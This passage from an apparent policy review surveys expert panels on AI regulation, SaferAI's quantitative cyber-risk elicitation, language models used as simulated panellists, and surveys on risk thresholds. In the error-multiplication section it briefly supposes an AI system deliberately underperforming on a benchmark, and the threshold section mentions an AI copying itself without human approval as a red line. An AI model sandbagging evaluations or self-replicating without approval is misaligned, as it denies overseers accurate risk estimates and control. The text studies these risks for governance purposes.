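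In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

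The accord fits the panel's expectations because it is voluntary, but it doesn't fit neatly into RAND's categories. Legally required audits were among the least promising measures, yet companies have agreed to audits without a legal requirement, and to a date set with the government. The initiative came through the White House, although Romanosky and colleagues had expected progress mainly elsewhere.

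The accord may achieve little, and the deadline for hiring auditors has not yet passed. The panel's forecast can't be scored yet because its period ends sometime between 2030 and 2035. Even then, a "low" likelihood will be hard to score, since unlikely events sometimes happen. If the panel had given a probability, researchers could at least have combined it with other forecasts and checked how often events of that kind happened.

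State legislators have been more active on AI than Congress. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI, so the total is poor evidence that states are acting on catastrophic risks. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. The White House framework would remove much of that opportunity if it became law.

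### The European Policy Delphi

Ojanen and colleagues questioned European experts in spring 2024, as the EU was completing the AI Act, a law that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Most of their 29 panellists came from universities, think tanks, the European Commission and the European Parliament, and three came from industry. Panellists rated how probable and how desirable various developments were in the first round, and mostly rated policy options in the second.

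The second questionnaire contained new questions instead of repeating the first round's items, and it mentioned only the general findings of the first. Seven of the 19 people who answered it had not taken part before. Ojanen and colleagues write that they made these changes because the first round had produced too much material to send back in full, they wanted to move on to specific policies, and newcomers could not have revised answers they had never given.

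The study can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because no panellist rated the same item twice. It resembles two surveys in a row, with the first helping the researchers to write the second. Some arguments also went unanswered. One panellist wrote that people are adopting AI faster than anyone can understand its effects, so governments may need quicker ways of making decisions. Another called the idea that regulation lags behind innovation an old argument that isn't always true, and wrote that the purpose of regulation is to set out the values new technologies must meet. Full feedback would have let each respond to the other, and a Policy Delphi is largely meant for that kind of exchange.

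Admitting new panellists probably did less damage. Ojanen and colleagues found no systematic difference between the ratings of returning and new panellists, but with 12 people in one group and seven in the other, only a large difference would have stood out. The design also avoids the RAND study's difficulty in explaining changed ratings, because it produces none. Changes in repeated ratings would have been hard to explain here too, because the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, between the two rounds.

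### Enforcement and legal wording

The main finding came from the second round, in which eighteen panellists rated six ways of keeping EU regulation "future-proof", meaning able to cope with new kinds of AI. The scale ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

| Way of keeping AI regulation future-proof | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the authorities that enforce it | 4.44 |
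| Updates through implementing and delegated acts | 3.94 |
| A definition of AI that favours no particular technology | 3.61 |
| Stricter rules for riskier uses | 3.61 |
| Technical standards written with industry | 3.56 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 3.39 |

Implementing and delegated acts are detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under powers an existing law gives it. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under supervision before they have to comply with every rule. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the future of AI regulation will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. Several panellists criticised the Commission for weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and one wrote that regulation solves nothing without competent authorities that can both enforce and advise.

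Enforcement and wording are less distinct here than that conclusion implies. The second-rated option is a way of rewriting the rules, so the ratings come closer to showing that panellists cared more about what happens after a law passes than about how legislators first draft it. It was also easy for panellists to call funding very important, because they didn't have to choose between a well-funded regulator and anything else they wanted.

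Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that having so few industry experts may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They think the shortage matters less for the finding about implementation, because companies also want legal certainty. But a company can want both clear rules and a weak regulator, so a panel with more industry members might well have rated enforcement lower.

Wording and enforcement also depend on each other. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the legal research institute LawAI discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and suggests that legal uncertainty about the reporting duty may be partly why OpenAI did not report it. A better-funded regulator could publish guidance or test the point in court, but unclear wording would make its job harder, so more money is not guaranteed to help. Regulators' powers could also shrink. In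 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying its digital laws, and Ojanen and colleagues fear that the change could remove some of the tools authorities need to enforce the AI Act.

### When "neutral to unlikely" counts as consensus

Ojanen and colleagues define high, medium and low consensus as 80, 70 and 60 percent of answers falling on two neighbouring points of the scale. Their examples use two points at one end, but in their results the pair can include the neutral midpoint. The table applies the rule to five first-round statements that panellists rated for probability, and also shows the share without neutral answers.

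| Statement | Largest neighbouring pair | Level of consensus | Share without neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | Likely or very likely, 81% | High | 81% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models | Neutral or unlikely, 82% | High | 46% |
| Strong global governance will exist by the end of the decade | Neutral or unlikely, 68% | Low | 37% |
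| The AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | Neutral or likely, 67% | Low | 34% |
| EU regulation will drive innovation and companies elsewhere | Neutral or unlikely, 68% | Low | 46% |

The last column counts everyone on the chosen side of neutral, including those who picked the extreme answer. Only the first statement would still reach even the lowest level of consensus. The second scored slightly higher than the first, but 41 percent of the panel chose "neutral" and 41 percent chose "unlikely". Fewer than half the panellists thought severe restrictions unlikely, and the median answer was neutral.

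In answer to a question about probability, "neutral" could mean even odds, no idea, or that it depends on how strict a "severe" restriction is. Grouping these panellists with those who chose "unlikely" counts them all as mild sceptics. Under this rule, a panel that knows nothing about a question can easily reach high consensus. If 10 percent choose "unlikely", 75 percent "neutral" and 15 percent "likely", then 90 percent agree on "neutral to likely". The rule Saeri and colleagues used had the opposite weakness of making consensus hardest to reach in the middle of the scale.

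A second-round question drew much clearer agreement. Ojanen and colleagues asked whether EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, assessments of whether products meet the rules, and codes of practice. Of the panellists, 45 percent disagreed and 35 percent strongly disagreed. The paper labels this high consensus, but its rule requires more than 80 percent, so a total of exactly 80 should strictly count as medium. Still, four out of five panellists rejecting the idea is far stronger evidence of a shared view than 82 percent choosing "neutral to unlikely", although the paper gives both results the same label.

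### Wanting a policy and expecting it

Ojanen and colleagues emphasise a gap between what their panel wanted and what it expected. Global AI governance by the end of the decade scored 4.38 out of 5 for desirability but 2.91 for probability. New ways for citizens to take part in AI policy, such as citizen panels, scored 4.14 and 2.82. They conclude that panellists considered these desirable measures the most improbable.

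The average ratings of 2.91 and 2.82 are only just below neutral, however, so the panel was more unsure than pessimistic. It rated two other developments as least probable. The departure of innovation and companies because of EU regulation scored 2.64, and the panel did not want it. Severe restrictions on larger models scored 2.68, and the panel wanted them only slightly, with a desirability score of 3.33.

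It is also easy to give high desirability scores when nothing has to be sacrificed. When panellists had to rank five aspects of AI governance, citizen participation came last, though the average ranks were close together. The statement on global governance that scored 4.38 gave the United Nations as an example of how it might come about, but when panellists rated five forums for cooperation in the second round, the UN system came last with 2.79. International agreements such as those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, scored 3.58. Panellists may want strong global institutions but doubt the existing ones.

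Romanosky and colleagues asked their panel about feasibility, which is not the same as probability. A measure is feasible if a government could carry it out, and probable only if a government is also likely to try. For example, licensing the largest AI models would be feasible but improbable in a country that has a capable regulator and a draft law but no party that wants to pass it. Ojanen and colleagues sometimes conflate the two, describing desirable policies as "less probable and feasible" although their first-round ratings covered only probability. RAND's researchers distinguished them more clearly by also reporting how likely the panel thought comprehensive federal action was.

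The RAND study has a different problem. A label like "most promising" can combine desirability and feasibility in a way that hides both. A measure that experts badly want but think impossible could end up beside one that they think easy but barely useful. Which one deserves attention depends on the reader. A small charity can do little to change the politics, so feasibility should matter a lot to it. A president or party leader can change what is feasible, and would learn more from the desirability ratings alone.

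Feasibility ratings can also affect how feasible a policy is. If researchers report that experts see little chance of federal rules, legislators may put their effort elsewhere, making the rules less likely. Romanosky and colleagues' advice to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government is reasonable for people with limited time, but it would have this effect if enough people followed it.

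The two panels' conclusions on voluntary measures are therefore compatible. The American experts were choosing among options in early 2025, when their country had no comprehensive AI law and a new government was removing the oversight it had inherited. The Europeans were asked what policy should rely on, when their own binding law was nearly complete. One European panellist argued that market competition makes self-regulation unsuitable, citing AI companies that broke promises to give the UK early access to their models for testing. An American panellist could have accepted that example and still rated voluntary standards as the best option available.

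## Small panels that put numbers on AI risk

Romanosky's and Ojanen's panels answered mostly on rating scales, so their results can't show how much harm a law would prevent. Some regulators now want figures. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate the risks from those models with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop with 22 experts, point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code doesn't define such methods and that nobody agrees on what they are. The research organisation SaferAI has tried one candidate method on cyberattacks, asking small panels of experts for numerical estimates and combining them into a figure for expected damage.

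### Four questions, asked twice

SaferAI's panels follow the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first studies the background material and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. The organisers show the experts one another's figures and reasons, and the group discusses them. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging.

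The live discussion makes this a modified Delphi and weakens the protection of anonymity. Keeping the second estimate private preserves some of that protection, because nobody has to defend the estimate in front of the group.

For each quantity, the experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

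The fourth question is there because people mean different things by "plausible". One expert may give a range that is 60 percent likely to contain the truth, and another a range that is 95 percent likely to. Before comparing ranges, the organisers convert them to a common confidence level, often 80 percent, by stretching or shrinking each side:

- new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (common level ÷ stated confidence)
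- new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (common level ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 percent, with a range of 20 to 50 percent and a stated confidence of 60 percent. Converting the range to 80 percent confidence keeps the best guess at 30 and multiplies the distance from it to each end by 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.33. The lower distance grows from 10 points to 13.3 and the upper from 20 to 26.7, so the new range is about 16.7 to 56.7 percent.

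The formula is only an approximation. If the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, the range should grow by a factor of about 1.52 instead of 1.33. The formula can also produce impossible probabilities. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 5 percent and a lowest value of 1 percent with 50 percent confidence, converting the range to 90 percent confidence gives a lower limit of −2.2 percent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a probability curve to each expert's answers, which keeps every probability between 0 and 100 percent.

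As in a standard Delphi, the experts don't have to agree by the end. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The average takes account of any remaining differences.

### Two groups, two answers

In a March 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts how much a criminal group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malicious software would improve with access to an AI system. The researchers described the AI's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions that lists the fastest human team's solving time for each puzzle. The experts saw five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they assumed it was the hardest one the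 AI could reliably solve and estimated the group's chance of success. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25 percent.

Of the 20 people invited to the panel, 11 accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. The researchers excluded another two who had misunderstood the question, so only five people's answers remained for the three hardest puzzles. Panelists had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion.

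On average, the experts estimated that the AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. They estimated that a system able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. AI has improved a lot since then, so the lower range is now mainly of historical interest.

The experts worked in two separate groups, which turned out to be the most informative part of the design. These are their estimates for the second-hardest puzzle:

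| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (three experts) | 40, 55, 60% | 55, 60, 60% |
| Group B (two experts) | 32, 35% | 33, 33% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Discussion narrowed disagreement within each group but widened it between the two. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition puzzles are tidy and isolated while real operations are messy, and that few people know how to use AI well. A study with only one of these groups would have reported either about 58 percent or 33 percent, with close agreement within the group.

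By then the groups had also discussed three easier puzzles, so even their "before" figures were no longer independent. One expert in group B wrote of the last puzzle that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard the task was to how closely it resembled a real network. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

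The biggest revision was on the easiest puzzle, where one expert lowered their estimate from 75 percent to 30. The expert may have misread the question at first, since solving a seven-minute puzzle is weak evidence that an AI could triple a criminal group's chance of success. This change accounts for most of the fall in the average of the seven experts who answered, from 35 percent to 28. A second round can be worthwhile even if it only catches misunderstandings.

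### Fifty estimates from each expert

The pilot covered one step in one kind of attack, while the method Murray, Barrett and colleagues published in December 2025 estimates the damage from a whole attack scenario. It multiplies four factors: the number of criminal groups involved, how often each tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The researchers first use past incidents and published statistics to estimate these factors for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, and then ask experts how the figures would change at several levels of AI ability.

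The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates in all, with ranges, confidence levels and reasons. Between two rounds of private work, the experts met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Murray and colleagues say that one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

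The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the losses, than over probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling, and probably also because the experts were uncertain about systems that did not yet exist.

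The experts moved closer together between rounds but still disagreed widely. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) analysed the individual answers and found that a measure of the panel's spread fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. Fritz also co-authored the original study. Nobody knows whether the revised figures were more accurate.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they might if disagreement made them doubt themselves. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts were therefore nearly as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. They could still be right, because an outlier may know something the others don't.

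Other answers look more like slips. One expert, apparently overlooking the supplied estimate for a world without AI, gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. In a panel of nine, each person has 11 percent of the weight, so one such slip can noticeably change the result.

The team mostly relied on one expert reviewer per scenario to check the starting figures. To test this safeguard, Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three, suggesting 60 percent for one that the team had raised from 50 to 85. This is encouraging, but the team had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, and the changes were large. The test also can't show whether the reviewer would have said 60 without first seeing 85.

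### How errors multiply

An attack usually has to succeed at several stages, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The experts estimate each chance assuming the attacker has already got through the previous stage. For example, if an attack has five stages with a true chance of 50 percent each, it succeeds 3.1 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If the experts estimate 60 percent at every stage, the result is 7.8 percent, about two and a half times the true figure. If they also overestimate the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage by 50 percent each, their estimate of annual damage is more than eight times the true figure.

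Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With estimates of 60, 40, 60, 40 and 50 percent, the product is 2.9 percent, close to the true value. The main danger is therefore a shared error, such as an expert's tendency to overrate AI. Flawed tests can also cause shared errors. If a benchmark understates what a system can do, perhaps because the system deliberately underperforms, nearly every estimate based on that benchmark will be too low.

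The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Suppose one expert estimates 50 percent at each of the five stages and another estimates 90 percent. Averaging their estimates first gives 70 percent at each stage, which multiplies to 17 percent overall. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 3 and 59 percent, which average to 31 percent. The nine-expert study also keeps each expert's estimates together. In each run, its computer simulation picks one expert at random and draws every value from that person's answers, so it never mixes one expert's estimate for one stage with another's for the next.

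This keeps each expert's view of the attack consistent, but one expert with very high estimates can dominate the average. In the human panel's results, the average increase in risk was above the middle half of the simulated values, so a minority of very high values pulled it up. A median would have been less sensitive to them, but the average is the right figure for expected damage if the high estimates are accurate.

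The calculation also leaves out some links between the factors. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They see more value in comparing scenarios and in showing experts exactly where they disagree. This caution matters for anyone comparing such figures with a legal limit on acceptable risk.

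### Should better experts count for more?

SaferAI's simulation gives every expert the same weight by picking each one equally often. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed the best-known alternative, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, the experts give a median and a range they think is 90 percent likely to contain the answer.

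Suppose an expert gives 90 percent ranges for ten test questions, and only six contain the true answer. An expert whose ranges were 90 percent reliable would do that badly only about 1.3 percent of the time, so this expert is almost certainly overconfident. Cooke's method scores experts on the same principle, but also checks whether the truth falls above and below their medians about equally often. It then rewards narrow ranges, because a range of 0 to 100 percent always contains the true percentage but gives no information. Experts whose calibration is too poor can receive no weight.

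Such weights don't always change the answer much. Lorenz and Fritz re-examined a 2019 study in which 22 ice specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When Lorenz and Fritz weighted the experts equally, they got a median close to the published one, which used Cooke's weights.

Good test questions are hard to find for AI risk. They need known answers and must resemble the real questions, but Murray and colleagues say there is no verifiable data linking benchmark scores to how much AI helps attackers. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks. A question about last year's ransom payments has an answer, but it tests knowledge of past crime more than judgment about what a more capable AI would change.

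Controlled experiments could provide better questions. Experts could predict the difference in results between a group with access to an AI and a group without it. Murray and colleagues hope to make such predictions for planned cybersecurity experiments. But these experiments are expensive, running one on a government's elite hackers is unrealistic, and the results apply only to the AI systems that exist at the time.

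Researchers could more easily ask experts to predict a new AI system's benchmark score. That would test how well the experts understand AI progress, but it wouldn't have settled the argument in the pilot, where the two groups disagreed about what the scores mean outside the benchmark.

### Language models as panellists

The human experts in the December study covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model answered in a single round because a second round hadn't noticeably improved the estimates. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

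On the one scenario that both kinds of panel covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human experts' and always within 15 percent. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When multiplied together, the human panel's probabilities and quantities gave a much higher estimate of the added risk, in places more than ten times higher. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated experts' estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

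In two of the eight scenarios, the calculated damage from attacks was lower with current AI than without it. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another was that they gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which can lower an average even when the most likely value rises. For quantities, the team used a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the starting values are 10, 20 and 200, the average is about 48. If a simulated expert answers 10, 25 and 60, the most likely value is higher but the average drops to about 28. The drop comes from the lower maximum, which implies a confidence about the worst cases that the expert may not have meant to express.

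Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Their panels also had five invented experts, but answered in two rounds. Between rounds, a language model summarised the estimates and arguments without naming the experts. To check the panels against known answers, the researchers hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error on three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Using the other systems' average score as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

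The estimates became much worse when the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, which suggests that the panels were using relevant knowledge and not just extending a pattern in the numbers. The models might have memorised some scores, but when asked to recall them with no other information, they made errors about three to four times as large. The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty, and their ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

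Comparisons with human panels gave mixed results. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points away from group B on average. It was much closer to one group than the other, and nobody knows which group was right.

For the nine-expert study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. The panels estimated how many criminal groups would be active if attackers had the most capable AI, starting from 10 without AI. The median was 30 for the human panel, 27 for GPT-5.1's and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1's. Both simulated panels estimated that melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human figure.

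One large disagreement came from an ambiguous question about ransoms. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The human experts estimated the size of a payment when a victim pays. Four of the five experts in each simulated panel instead started from about $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every simulated expert started close to $550,000.

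In the first version, feedback made one panel's misreading worse. The only member of the Opus panel that had interpreted the question correctly saw the others' much lower figures and cut an estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 to "moderate downward". The same thing could happen in a human panel, but Lorenz and Fritz could trace the error in the models' recorded reasoning and rerun the exercise, which would be hard to do with nine busy specialists. Repeating the nine-expert study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes.

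### Can copies of a model agree?

When one language model plays all five members of a panel, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the nine-expert scenario, estimates from different invented experts on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 after. Estimates from the same invented expert on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of expert. On the pilot's questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points.

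Extra copies add little. By a standard formula, if k panellists are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent panellists. With a correlation of 0.9, five copies are equivalent to about 1.09 independent panellists, and a hundred to only 1.11. Human experts also share errors because they read the same reports and follow the same news, but their experience usually varies more. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between different models, because feedback makes the final spread misleadingly small.

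Lorenz and Fritz cite two 2024 studies in which language models answered ordinary forecasting questions almost as accurately as human crowds. The SaferAI and Scalable Delphi studies used models from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

But people eventually learn the answer to a forecasting question. As Lorenz and Fritz point out, this isn't so for the chance that a certain kind of attack would succeed with a certain AI. One successful attack is consistent with an estimate of 10 percent or 60 percent, and by the time anyone had counted enough attacks to tell which estimate was closer, both the AI and the defences would have changed. Good forecasting scores are a reason to let AI systems join these panels, but they don't show that any forecaster, human or AI, can estimate such chances accurately.

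## Whether experts agree on risk thresholds

Experts largely agree on what a good risk threshold should be like, but much less on where to set one or how to justify it. A regulator with an accurate estimate of the danger from an AI system would still have to decide how much danger is too much. Governments and companies have started to decide this in advance by setting thresholds above which a developer must take extra precautions or stop.

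### Kinds of threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do and what safeguards its developer has in place. A developer might promise to restrict access to any model that reliably solves hacking puzzles that take the best human teams several hours. Some people use the term for the ability alone and treat the safeguards as the response to it. A red line is a stricter threshold that applies whatever safeguards are in place, such as an AI being able to copy itself without human approval.

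Training-compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose AI models that may pose systemic risks. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of harm. People care about harm itself, which is hard to estimate. Using a compute limit to enforce a limit on harm requires a chain of estimates linking compute to harm.

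Suppose 200 criminal groups try to build and use malicious software each year, and each group that succeeds causes $20 million of damage. Without AI, 25 percent succeed, so the damage is $1 billion a year. A government decides that AI may add at most $400 million a year. That allows 20 more groups to succeed, which would raise the success rate to 35 percent.

The government then has to work out which AI systems would push the rate above 35 percent. In SaferAI's pilot, one group of experts estimated that an AI able to solve the second-hardest puzzle would raise it to 33 percent, and the other group estimated about 58 percent. The AI adds $320 million by the first estimate, which is allowed, and about $1.3 billion by the second, which is more than three times the limit. Both groups could accept the government's risk threshold and still disagree about whether to release the model.

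The last step, translating an ability into a compute threshold, goes out of date as training methods improve. If models first solve that puzzle after 10²⁶ operations of training, a regulator could set the threshold there. But if better methods cut the compute needed to a third, models with the same ability would take only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and fall under the threshold. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The American threshold would not have covered those models even if Trump had kept the order.

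### What 166 experts said in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, is the largest survey on the subject. The researchers invited 379 people in September and October 2024, of whom 268 were from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest were AI researchers outside it. The 166 people who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could add their reasons.

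The survey was anonymous but, like the 2023 survey that Jonas Schuett also led, had only one round, so it was not a Delphi. All questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last.

| Statement | Mean agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
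| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on those in other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
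| Risk thresholds should be based on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |

The participants agreed strongly that thresholds need a justification, but only mildly with three ways of providing one, which received almost equal support. These methods can give very different answers. For example, a limit borrowed from aviation might rule out an AI system that would pass a cost-benefit analysis because it is expected to save many lives.

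The agreement that compute should not be used alone is also easier to reach than it looks, because people who think compute thresholds are useless can agree with it, and so can people who want them as a first filter. Answers in the survey varied most on whether to have compute thresholds at all. Supporters said that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can check it, while critics thought that developers could get around the limits and that the limits would soon be obsolete. In a public consultation that the researchers ran alongside the survey, 26 of 45 participants wanted compute thresholds combined with other kinds of threshold, and only three thought they were enough by themselves.

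Participants from the private sector tended to oppose using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (average score −0.17), while other participants tended to support it (0.79). The comparison probably covered only 12 people from companies and 33 from elsewhere, because all the published private-sector averages are multiples of one twelfth and all the others are multiples of one thirty-third.

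The average response on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release was exactly zero, which could again reflect two opposing groups whose answers cancelled out. Schuett and colleagues connect the result with doubts about current methods of estimating risk. If those doubts explain the objections, a second round could have asked whether the objectors would accept an automatic rule once the methods improved.

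A second round could also have clarified some of the wording. Participants supported a threshold above which risks are unacceptable (1.25) and another below which they are broadly acceptable (0.91), but they were neutral on whether there should be two tiers, one of each kind (0.02). Some may have wanted more than two, although that option scored only 0.50. The statement "thresholds should be future-proof" scored 1.47, but the researchers concede that this could mean thresholds that survive technical change or ones that governments update often, so people who wanted opposite things may have given the same answer.

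The researchers did not ask participants whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI. They acknowledge that this omission may have suggested that thresholds are, and some participants questioned that idea in their comments.

### The discussion in Paris

The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought experts together to discuss thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Participants included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU AI Office, and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records arguments without names or votes, so readers can't tell how many people held each view.

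Much of the discussion was about whether the numerical limits of older industries can be applied to AI. Doubters argued that AI systems are new, change constantly and have caused few recorded incidents, and that people use them for so many purposes that the risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed its thresholds.

AI's novelty is only part of the difficulty in setting a risk threshold. Aviation limits are set per unit of use, such as a flight-hour. If a country's planes fly 20 million hours a year, a limit of one failure per billion flight-hours means about one failure every 50 years, which investigators can compare with the record. AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. Conversations would be easy to count, but a single conversation that helps someone make a bioweapon matters more than a billion harmless ones. A yearly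 limit for each model would ignore how many people use it.

Several participants also said that it is difficult to translate between risk and capability thresholds, and that organisations have set thresholds differently because of uncertainty about how to model the risks.

The account describes "an emerging consensus" among AI developers, whose safety frameworks often set capability thresholds for the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. But the companies may have reached the same conclusion separately or copied one another, and participants warned of groupthink. They also cautioned against holding every danger to the same standard of evidence, since autonomous AI, unlike cybercrime, is unfamiliar.

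### Nobody was asked for a number

The survey, the Paris discussion and the panels covered in earlier sections did not ask experts what probability of what harm would be unacceptable. SaferAI's experts estimated how large a risk is, and Saeri and colleagues used 10 percent only as a reference level for comparing risks. None of these results therefore gives a government a numerical limit it could adopt. Support for having such limits was also lukewarm. In the 2024 survey, the statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative scored 0.62, and 32 percent of participants neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement.

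A risk threshold combines severity and probability, and researchers don't yet agree even on the severity. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, count a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, and call the line somewhat arbitrary. Saeri and colleagues used the same dollar figure but a million deaths. Panelists asked for "the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe" could therefore give different answers simply because they pictured disasters that differed a hundredfold in size. A Delphi on the question would do better to fix the scale of harm in one round and ask for probabilities in the next. Even then, much of the remaining disagreement would be about values.

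### Grading the companies' own thresholds

Without a common standard, each AI company decides what level of risk is acceptable and publishes the decision in a safety framework, a policy for managing the dangers of its most advanced systems. Alaga and colleagues proposed that outside experts grade these frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including how likely the company is to follow its framework and how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if followed.

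One of the three suggested grading methods was a Delphi study with a workshop between rounds, where the experts would discuss the combined grades and anonymous summaries of their reasons.

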